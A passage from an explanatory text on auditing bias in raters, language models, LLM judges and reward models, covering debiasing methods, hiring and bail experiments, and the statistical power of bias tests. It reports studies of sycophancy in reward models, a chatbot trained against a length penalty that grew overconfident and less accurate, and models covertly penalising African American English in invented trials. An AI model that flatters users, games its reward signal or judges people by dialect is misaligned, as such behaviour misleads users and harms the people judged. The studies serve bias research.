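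On a dataset that labels US adults by whether they earn more than $50,000, the method cut the gap between groups' predictions from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. Those labels record incomes rather than raters' opinions, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the predictions came closer to the truth.

The choice of fairness rule matters even when an analyst knows what kind of mistake the raters make. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies raters who wrongly reject some qualified members of one group. Under certain conditions, training finds the best classifier if the classifier must accept equal shares of the people labelled "qualified" in each group. A stricter rule, equalized odds, also requires equal acceptance rates among the people labelled "unqualified", which rules out the best classifier. The perfect model in the applicant example would fail equalized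 odds because it accepts 50 people in B whom the raters wrongly labelled "unqualified" and nobody with that label in A.

A second approach uses differences between groups of raters. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues found in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2022) that native English speakers labelled 16.9% of a set of Wikipedia comments toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers. Their method, GroupAnno, models each rater's tendency to make errors as an overall average plus the effects of the rater's groups and an effect specific to that rater. It starts from the majority vote and estimates these tendencies and the correct labels together, much as the Dawid–Skene method does.

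GroupAnno therefore assumes that the right label is whichever best explains the raters' answers after group differences are removed. If native and non-native speakers share a prejudice, it becomes part of the estimated truth. The test on Wikipedia comments couldn't expose this, because Liu and colleagues used the majority label as the answer key wherever more than 80% of raters agreed. For a set of meeting transcripts, they had a better answer key, made by raters who discussed the labels until they agreed. GroupAnno matched 82.5% of those labels, compared with 78.6% for a simple majority vote. But a bias the raters share can also survive discussion among them.

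*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgments count. The system learns to predict how each rater would label a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system repeatedly draws matching raters, predicts their votes and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset implied, and 14% of the classifications changed.

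Here the right label is the one a suitable jury would choose. This makes the choice of standard visible, but the 14% measures how much that choice matters, not how much bias the juries removed.

The fourth approach trains a model on pairs in which a known cue accompanies the worse answer. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers in which one was already marked as preferred. For cues such as length, confident tone or flattery, they had GPT-4o write extra losing answers that contained subtle errors and displayed the cue prominently. GPT-4o then checked that the original winner was still better, which removed 11.9% of the examples. Training rewarded the judge for choosing the original winner. This method depends on the assumptions that the original preferences are right about quality and that the cue should never count in an answer's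 favour. If the people who supplied those preferences had a different bias, the training would preserve it.

### When the test resembles the training

Zhou and colleagues tested their judges on a new benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. For seven surface cues, they rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse answer had the cue and the better one lacked it. The main score is

bias sensitivity = correct choices that become wrong after the change / choices that were correct before it

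The table shows results for a scoring judge built on Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary training on preferences as the comparison.

| | Ordinary training | Training with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Bias sensitivity | 31.2% | 9.3% |
| Accuracy on the original pairs | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on the altered pairs | 60.0% | 83.7% |

Sensitivity fell sharply, but the last row leaves it unclear whether the judge learned to ignore the cues. A judge that ignored them should do about equally well on both versions of a pair. This one did better on the altered version, which suggests that it may have learned to treat a cue as a sign of a bad answer. Or the altered pairs may have been easier, since the researchers used another model to discard those whose better answer was no longer clear.

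The benchmark can't settle this for surface cues because the better answer never has the cue. The invented figures below show what a test that included such cases could reveal about length.

| Judge | Accuracy when the worse answer is longer | Accuracy when the better answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 80% | 80% |
| Favours long answers | 60% | 95% |
| Distrusts long answers | 95% | 60% |

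Going by the first column alone, the third judge looks the least biased. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would have a bias sensitivity of zero on such a test.

Results on other benchmarks give the method some support. The retrained Llama judge improved on three of four general tests, including a rise from 67.3% to 70.1% on RM-Bench, but fell from 60.6% to 56.6% on JudgeBench. The gains show that the training didn't just teach the judge to pass JudgeBiasBench.

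### Hiding an association without removing it

A method can also lower a score by removing the one signal the score measures. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far it leaned toward "she" or "he" on the line between them. Debiasing methods removed that lean from words such as "nurse", so the score fell almost by definition.

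Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that gender associations remained in word embeddings after debiasing. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender before debiasing and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which gender each word had leaned towards. On the other 4,000, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time with the original embeddings and 88.9% with one debiased set, compared with 50% for guessing. For a second debiasing method, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.5%.

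These experiments prove only that the information survived. A particular system might not use it, but a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could still learn to favour words associated with men, even if none of those words were closer to "he" than to "she".

Later studies found a similar gap in chatbots. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared what models associated with African Americans when asked directly and when shown text in African American English. In some comparisons, they paired that text with a version that differed only in dialect.

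They compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, a predecessor not trained on human feedback, to see what that training changed. The adjectives the models associated with African Americans by name became more favourable, rising from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5 on a scale from −2 to 2. Those associated with the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of feedback.

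The dialect also affected decisions. Across the models tested, defendants in invented trials were convicted 68.7% of the time when their statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Murderers were sentenced to death 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively.

Hofmann and colleagues report that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. But the human participants chose adjectives for a named group, while the models responded to dialect. People can also react badly to dialect. In one experiment the paper cites, listeners judged the same speaker to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he gave an alibi in African American English.

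Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a test that psychologists use to study associations people may not report. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on standard tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between people, for example, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave eight models lists of words and asked them to assign each word to one of two names or groups, such as Julia or Ben. The score is

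share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype − 1

A score of 1 means that every word followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall association. The models showed stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics. In a second test they decided, for example, which of two invented candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. They again showed bias on 19 topics, though it was weaker.

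Some of the word-association results may exaggerate prejudice. GPT-4 assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", but "black" and "white" are also colours with associations of their own. The effect was smaller but still present with African and Arab names. Both studies used models now several generations old. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* examines implicit bias in clinical decisions, where a model that avoids overt stereotypes could still treat patients unequally.

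### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Debiasing can remove a model's reliance on one feature without improving the model overall. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot to produce answers that a reward model scored highly. In some runs, they subtracted points for length.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
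| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. However, accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, and sycophancy didn't clearly change.

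The usual way to check a corrected reward model is to score it on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or removes something useful, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set. This is because training produces new answers, which depend on the chatbot being trained. Suppose a corrected reward model ignores length but still favours confidence. If a chatbot's answers all sound equally confident, training can't exploit that bias, but a chatbot that varies its tone can learn to sound more certain. Any check on the fixed set gives the same result in both cases.

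A correction can even fail on the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which reduced the average correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chatbot has to choose among answers to the same question, and when answers were compared that way on a set of open-ended requests, four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before.

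They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Twelve showed that a trained chatbot had improved overall, but none reported enough about its other biases to confirm that the correction had worked without strengthening another bias. This doesn't prove that the 30 methods failed.

### Some biases are easier to remove

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a correction that works inside a reward model. They compared the model's internal activity on long and short versions of correct answers and averaged the difference, which gave a direction associated with length. They then subtracted the part of the activity that lay along this direction:

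corrected activity = activity − (amount along the direction) × direction

The correction reduced biases involving length and expressions of doubt in all five reward models, and position bias in three. Before the correction, an older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised correct answers for being wordy. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers also lowered the uncorrected models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

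Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Subtracting a direction for agreement couldn't reduce these errors without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. Unlike length, which can change without affecting whether an answer is correct, agreement with the user is sometimes necessary for a correct answer.

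### What happens when people are debiased?

Researchers who study people face the same question of whether training changes judgment or just test performance. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that playing a training game reduced several common reasoning biases, and that much of the improvement lasted at least two months. The participants answered questions of the kind the game had taught them to handle, so they may have recognised what was being tested.

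Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge removed that clue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They trained 290 graduate students to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The students' schedules determined whether they trained before or after working on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them that the case measured bias. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their initial belief, so the training transferred to a problem they hadn't practised.

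Social prejudice has been harder to change. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (2016), Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine brief interventions, one of them a sham. All nine immediately lowered scores on a test of implicit racial preference, but none had an effect several hours to several days later.

### What makes a lower score good evidence?

The business case was convincing because it differed from the training and the students didn't know what it measured. A fall in measured bias on a comparable test is real evidence that a model's bias has shrunk, if the test uses different material from the training and developers didn't train the model on it or use it to choose between versions. If developers taught a model to ignore padding in school essays, an auditor could test it on job applications written by people who never saw the training examples.

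The test must also be able to detect overcorrection, so the cue should accompany better answers as often as worse ones. The test should also cover biases that might grow as the targeted one shrinks. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of the answers the trained chatbot produces. They also recommend repeating the test with a second chatbot of different origin. Even then, a bias that nobody measured could have grown.

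Fein and colleagues' length correction meets part of this standard. They had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to maths problems held back from the correction. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Maths answers can be checked without asking raters, so the accuracy result is evidence that the correction didn't remove useful information.

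A successful debiasing result shows only that a model is less biased than it was before. If padding an essay used to raise the model's score by 0.50 points and now raises it by 0.35, the model has improved, but it is still more biased than raters who add 0.30 points for the same padding.

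## What can outcomes that the raters did not produce show?

In the example of the 1,000 job applicants, the raters rejected 50 members of group B whom another model accepted, and the labels couldn't show who was right. The company could find out by hiring all 50. If 45 of them did the job well, the raters were wrong about those 45, even if they all agreed with one another. Job performance is an external criterion, meaning that it measures what the raters were judging but doesn't come from them. It can show who was right because the two possible worlds, which produced identical labels, would lead to different job performance.

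Companies seldom hire people they have rejected, so the hard part is usually getting outcomes for the people the raters turned down.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

Even biased recruiters are inconsistent, and a good mood or a lenient colleague sometimes gets a member of a disfavoured group an interview. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, modelled mathematically how an algorithm can learn from these chance interviews.

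In the model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Type 1 is more likely to pass, but the recruiter prefers type 0. Random influences sometimes outweigh that preference, so the recruiter picks type 1 with some probability q, which is at most a half. The algorithm learns from a record of who got an offer, and the record counts everyone who had no interview as a failure. With enough data, its scores approach

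score for type 1 = q × type 1's chance of passing

score for type 0 = (1 − q) × type 0's chance of passing

The algorithm then always picks the type with the higher score. Suppose type 1 passes 60% of interviews and type 0 passes 30%.

| | Recruiter picks type 1 25% of the time | Recruiter picks type 1 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's score for type 1 | 15% | 24% |
| Algorithm's score for type 0 | 22.5% | 18% |
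| Algorithm's choice | Always type 0 | Always type 1 |
| Recruiter's picks who pass | 37.5% | 42% |
| Algorithm's picks who pass | 30% | 60% |

The tipping point comes when the recruiter picks type 1 a third of the time. Below it, the algorithm does worse than the recruiter, because it copies the bias and removes the chance picks of type 1 that partly offset it. A bigger difference in quality between the types lowers the tipping point. If type 0 passed only 10% of interviews, the tipping point would be one pick in seven.

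Even in the last column, the algorithm scores type 1 only a third higher than type 0, although type 1 is twice as likely to pass. The distortion comes from counting people who weren't interviewed as failures. If the record showed who was interviewed, the algorithm could compare pass rates among interviewees and, given enough interviews, would choose type 1 in both columns.

Cowgill also proves that an algorithm's fit to past records is limited in the settings where it corrects bias most. Developers who look for a close fit will therefore tend to choose settings where an algorithm copies bias.

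### A hiring experiment

Cowgill tested these ideas at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The algorithm learned from several hundred thousand past applications which ones had led to an offer. As in the mathematical model, applicants the screeners rejected counted as failures, so the screeners' choices affected the labels. But an applicant also had to pass the interviews to count as a success.

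The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applications and approved about 800, all with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. Half of these applicants, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the human screeners decided whether to interview the other half. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

When the screeners decided, about 50% of the approved applicants got an interview. The automatic invitations raised this by 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining applicants had withdrawn. The extra interviewees were people whom the algorithm liked and the screeners would have rejected. Their pass rate is

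increase in the offer rate / increase in the interview rate

It came to 37%, which means that the screeners would have cost about 11 in every 100 approved applicants an offer.

These candidates were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom the algorithm and the screeners both chose, even though the second group had two approvals. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the amount of code they added and deleted.

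The gains came from candidates with less conventional backgrounds, including women, racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges and people without a referral. This is good evidence that the screeners had underrated such candidates, at least for this job at this company. Cowgill reports that, as the theory predicts, the effects were strongest for people whom screeners usually rejected but judged inconsistently. The 2020 draft gives no figures for this.

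An auditor who looked only at the algorithm's formula could have reached the wrong conclusion. If an algorithm takes off one point for inexperience and the screeners take off three, replacing the screeners with the algorithm helps inexperienced applicants, even though the algorithm penalises them. In the experiment, the algorithm's weight on a characteristic and its effect on applicants with that characteristic often had opposite signs.

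Some hiring experiments have no later outcome to check the scores against. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, had tech professionals score applicants for a web developer job. Women got lower scores than men when the evaluators could see names, and equal scores when they couldn't. Showing the evaluators an AI tool's scores closed the gap even with the names visible. But the experiment had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job, so it couldn't show how accurate the tool was.

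### When outcomes exist only for some people

A court can't jail people at random, as a company can interview extra applicants. In the United States, a judge often decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Defendants in jail can't skip a court date, so we can observe only whether released defendants turn up. The title of *The Selective Labels Problem* refers to this situation, in which human decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can see. If judges jail many harmless members of one group, which is the kind of mistake that matters here, the records contain no outcomes that would expose it.

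*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes with experts' decisions where the experts are consistent. This helps if those decisions are right, but experts who share a bias can also be consistent.

A better solution exists where courts assign cases to judges almost at random, because lenient and strict judges then see similar defendants. Suppose each sees 1,000. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss a court date, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 do. Now suppose an algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants to be jailed instead. If 50 of those 100 missed their court date, the remaining 800 missed 130, which is 14 fewer than the 800 the strict judge released. Every outcome in this calculation is on record because it uses only defendants whom a judge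 released.

*The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction. The method can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did, because nobody knows what the 100 defendants that judge jailed would have done if released.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges to evaluate an algorithm for bail decisions in New York City. Their simulations suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime (which here includes missed court dates) by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. In an earlier version (2017), they also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and found that judges seemed to treat noise as useful information.

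A single outcome may not measure everything a judge is trying to achieve. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer of a small child hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. An algorithm that beats judges at preventing missed court dates could still make worse release decisions overall.

### Comparing equally risky defendants

To show that an algorithm has less racial bias than judges, an auditor also has to compare black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, reports that black defendants were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have to pay money for their release, but, as with exam results, that gap alone doesn't prove bias. The auditor has to estimate how many people in each group, including those in jail, would behave a given way if released.

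Differences in judges' leniency can provide this estimate. Suppose that when judges release 70% of group B, 10% of those released miss a court date. The figure is 15% for judges who release 80% and 20% for judges who release 90%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 25%, so about 750 of every 1,000 people in group B would return to court. Suppose the same method gives 800 for group A.

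| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would return to court if released (estimate) | 800 | 750 |
| Released by a typical judge | 800 | 700 |
| Released and returned to court | 720 | 630 |
| Share of those who would return whom the judge releases | 90% | 84% |

The typical judge jails 10% of the people in A who would have returned and 16% of those in B. An auditor can repeat the calculation for the defendants an algorithm would release and check whether the algorithm's gap is smaller than six points. The estimate is most reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because it then requires little extrapolation.

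Companies that assign applications to screeners at random can use similar methods. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two algorithms that learned from which interviewees a Fortune 500 company eventually hired. A conventional algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring algorithm ranked applicants by the top of the plausible range for that chance, so someone with a 20% chance, give or take 15 points, came ahead of someone with a 25% chance, give or take 5. This gives interviews to people from groups the company knows little about, and their results then improve later predictions.

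| | Human screeners | Conventional algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of those chosen whom the company would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The second row relies on the assumption that applicants with similar résumés have similar prospects whether or not they got an interview. The random assignment offers some support for this, since applicants who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones. This suggests that the screeners didn't notice any quality that the résumés left out.

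Both algorithms predicted the outcome much better than the screeners did, but the conventional one cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. Among borderline applicants, those the exploring algorithm scored highly had better hiring outcomes and were more likely to be Black or Hispanic. The conventional algorithm was therefore probably missing good candidates, so a model that predicts an external outcome better than people do isn't necessarily fairer than they are.

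### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

In medicine, patients can sometimes supply the outcome themselves. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a scale that came from studies of white British patients decades ago. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This difference could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grade doesn't reflect.

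*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a neural network trained on 2,877 patients to predict their own pain scores from their knee X-rays, and tested on 1,295 others. If the racial gap in pain came entirely from causes outside the knee, it should be just as large among patients with equally bad X-rays, no matter who or what assessed the X-rays.

| Patients compared | Racial gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
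|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same score from the network | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race, so it had found something in the knee and was not just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, while networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average.

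The difference could affect treatment. The researchers simulated a rule under which knees with both severe pain and severe damage qualified to be considered for surgery. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's score doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%.

The network still explained only 16% of the variation in pain, against 10% for the grades, and the researchers couldn't tell which features it used. Its training also used radiologists' readings, because it learned to predict both pain and 19 features that radiologists look for. The radiologists were grading damage on a standard scale, not trying to predict pain, so the bias may lie in the scale. In that case, more careful radiologists would reproduce it.

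### What a few hundred gold labels can do

When there is no later outcome, the best criterion may be a small set of gold labels, for example from senior recruiters who have plenty of time. If the raters can judge the same applications, the auditor can compare their answers with the gold labels. But the raters may no longer be available, in which case the auditor has only their decisions about other applications.

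Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, propose a way to estimate each rater's bias anyway. It makes use of the tendency of models to copy the people who trained them. To measure Ben's bias against women, the auditor would take four steps:

1. Train a model to predict Ben's past decisions.
2. Adjust the model's cut-offs for men and women separately, so that it accepts as many of each as Ben did. This corrects for bias that training added.
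3. Apply the model to the applications with gold labels, to estimate what Ben would have decided.
4. Compare the shares of qualified men and qualified women that it accepts.

If Ben's model accepts 90 of 100 qualified men and 60 of 100 qualified women, his estimated bias is 30 percentage points. The auditor can give the same 200 applications to the AI model that might replace him. If that model accepts 88 of the men and 80 of the women, its gap is 8 points.

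Dong and colleagues prove that the method works if the model in the first step has the right mathematical form to represent the rater's decisions. The two sets of applications must also come from the same population. Otherwise, the model could show a gap that Ben doesn't have.

They tested the method with simulated raters on four real datasets, deliberately using models of the wrong form. The raters accepted about 95% of qualified men and between 50% and 90% of qualified women. With 100 gold labels per group, estimates of a rater's bias were wrong by an average of 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of bias. With 400 per group, the average error was 3 to 9 points. Comparing how many men and women each rater accepted gave errors of 12 to 25 points. The method could therefore pick out a rater with a 40-point gap, but it would struggle to tell a 5-point gap from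 a 10-point one. The researchers simulated both the gold labels and the decisions, so the results don't show how well the method works with real experts and raters.

### Reviewing the disagreements

Experts with little time can concentrate on the cases where the model and the raters disagree, because on a yes-or-no question only those cases can affect which is more accurate.

Suppose the model and the raters disagree about 60 applicants from group B, and a panel of experts reviews them.

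| | Applicants | Panel finds qualified | Panel finds unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts, raters reject | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Raters accept, model rejects | 10 | 7 | 3 |

If the panel is right, the model made the right decision in 43 of the 60 cases. It wrongly rejected 33 fewer qualified people than the raters did and wrongly accepted 7 more unqualified ones. These differences are exact even if the model and the raters also made hundreds of the same mistakes, because shared mistakes add equally to both counts.

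The panel has to review group A too, since the model may reject fewer qualified people in both groups and leave the gap between them unchanged. It should also review a random sample of the cases where the model and the raters agreed. The auditor needs that sample to estimate how many people in each group are qualified and so turn the counts into error rates.

The experts shouldn't know who made which decision. Mixing in the undisputed cases also helps here, because the experts then can't assume that every application is controversial. Selecting only one kind of disagreement would also distort the comparison. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reviewed only sentences in AI-written summaries that AI judges had rejected and people had let through, so they could count errors that the people had missed but not errors that only the people had caught.

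### When the criterion is biased too

An outcome can be independent of the raters and still be biased. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm's developers wanted to find the sickest patients, but trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Costs come from insurance claims rather than anyone's opinion of a patient. Judged by cost, the algorithm looked fair, because Black and White patients with the same score later had about the same costs.

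The algorithm was badly biased when judged by patients' health. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Correcting this would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who get extra help, from 17.7% to 46.5%.

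The measure of health may understate the algorithm's bias. It counts only diagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed ones. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target. Predicting a combination of cost and health reduced the bias substantially.

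Arrests are a similarly flawed stand-in for offences. The sensitivity analysis of COMPAS showed how much unrecorded crime could change a conclusion. Missed court dates are better in this respect because they don't depend on where the police patrol.

Interviewers may share the screeners' prejudices, which would bias the interview results. Cowgill extends the mathematical model to cover this. In the example where the recruiter picks type 1 candidates 40% of the time, the algorithm goes back to choosing type 0 if interviewers fail more than a quarter of the type 1 candidates who deserve to pass. If they fail more than half, the algorithm chooses type 0 no matter how inconsistent the recruiter is.

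But a biased criterion can make some findings more convincing. If the interviewers in the hiring experiment disliked unconventional candidates as much as the screeners did, those candidates passed despite that bias, and the screeners' mistake was even larger than it looked. If the candidates had failed, the result would have been ambiguous, because the interviewers' bias could have been the reason.

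An imperfect criterion can still identify the less biased judge. Suppose the raters underrate group B by 0.50 points and the model underrates it by 0.10.

| Criterion underrates B by | Raters appear to | Model appears to | Less biased according to the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Underrate B by 0.50 | Underrate B by 0.10 | Model |
| 0.20 | Underrate B by 0.30 | Overrate B by 0.10 | Model |
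| 0.40 | Underrate B by 0.10 | Overrate B by 0.30 | Raters |

The answer changes when the criterion's bias passes 0.30, halfway between the model's and the raters'. An auditor therefore only needs to show that a panel of experts is closer to the model's level of bias than to the raters', even if the panel is somewhat prejudiced. This is plausible if the experts have more time and better information, but less so if they trained the raters.

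### Questions without an outcome

No later event will show whether a poem was good or a comment was dehumanizing, but an auditor can check part of the answer to some questions of this kind. For example, an auditor can run the code in a chatbot's answer or look up its facts, even if the best tone is a matter of taste. These checks can show that raters are mistaken if they choose confident answers because they think such answers are more likely to be right, but not if they just enjoy confident prose.

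When the target is what a platform's users think of a comment, a survey of a random sample of users can serve as the external criterion. It shows whether the model or the panel of raters came closer to the users' views. The respondents have to resemble the users as a whole, including those who rarely answer surveys.

Questions of value are harder, because people may disagree about what the right answer depends on. Dong and colleagues accept that a universal, unbiased gold standard may not exist, and suggest using labels that reflect an organisation's own goals and values. For example, senior recruiters could spend a day deciding which of a few dozen applicants the company wants. Their labels could show that a model follows the company's policy more closely than hurried screeners do. The labels would not show whether the policy is fair, and a panel with other values might find the screeners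 less biased than the model.

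## How can a test for bias itself be tested?

A finding of no bias means little unless the test would have detected a bias that was present. Researchers can check this by planting a bias of known kind and size in the labels or a model and seeing whether the test detects it.

### Planting a bias

Suppose an auditor wants to check a test for length bias in essay scoring. A trial could have five steps:

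1. Collect essays with trusted scores, for example from a careful expert panel.
2. Corrupt the scores in a known way, such as adding half a point to every long essay.
3. Train one model on the corrupted scores and another on the originals.
4. Run the test on both models without telling the testers which is which.
5. Repeat with new samples and other sizes of bias. Record how often the test finds the planted bias, how often it reports one in the clean model, and how close its estimates are.

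The model may not learn the whole bias, just as student models in the weak-to-strong experiments avoided some of their supervisors' mistakes. If the model adds only 0.35 points to long essays, a test that measures 0.35 is correct. The auditor can find the true figure by scoring new essays with both models, or set it by adding a fixed bonus directly to a model's scores.

To check a test that compares a model with its raters, an auditor needs to know how biased each one is. The auditor could simulate raters who add 0.30 points for length, one model that adds 0.10, and another that adds 0.50. A useful test would find the first model less biased than the raters and the second more biased.

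Bias tests can detect bias in models yet disagree about which models are more biased. Guey, Bougault and colleagues ran ten bias tests on ten language models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026). Eight tests detected gender bias about occupations, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Rankings of six weaker models, which differed more in ability, agreed no better. Guey and colleagues think the tests probably measure different things, although with so few models they could rule out only strong agreement.

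### How many pairs are enough?

A test can also miss a bias because it is too small. For counterfactual pairs, the usual formula is

pairs needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / size of the effect)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the real effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero.

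In the earlier example, the raters' penalty for a foreign name was 0.20 points larger than the model's, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.5. The auditor therefore needs (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.20)² = 441 pairs. With 100 pairs, the test would miss the gap about 73% of the time. A gap of 0.10 would require four times as many pairs, or 1,764. Like the earlier confidence intervals, the formula assumes the pairs are independent.

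A test also loses power when few of its items contain the feature it is meant to detect. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) found that probes for demographic information in a language model's internal activity were almost perfect when every text mentioned a group. The probes scored only 0.55 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, on more realistic collections in which most texts mentioned no group. Hai and Li recommend calling a null result "underpowered" instead of "unbiased" when the sample was too small to detect the bias.

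### Showing that a bias is small

A statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that a bias is small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy comparisons, where such a result often means only that the sample was too small.

An auditor can use an equivalence test to show that a bias is small. The auditor decides in advance how large a bias would matter, say 0.10 points, and tests whether the data rule out both a penalty and a bonus of that size. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. The table shows three invented audits of a model's penalty for foreign names, with a standard deviation of 1.

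| Pairs | Estimated penalty | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be smaller than 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.21 | No | No |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

The first audit provides very little information about the model. The third shows a real penalty that is too small to matter by the auditor's standard.

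The choice of margin can decide the result. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares a model's biases at two dates a year apart. Five of nine biases passed the test for no meaningful change with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, but none passed with a margin of 0.10. One solution is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a different kind of experiment. For the first audit in the table, that margin would be 0.21 points.

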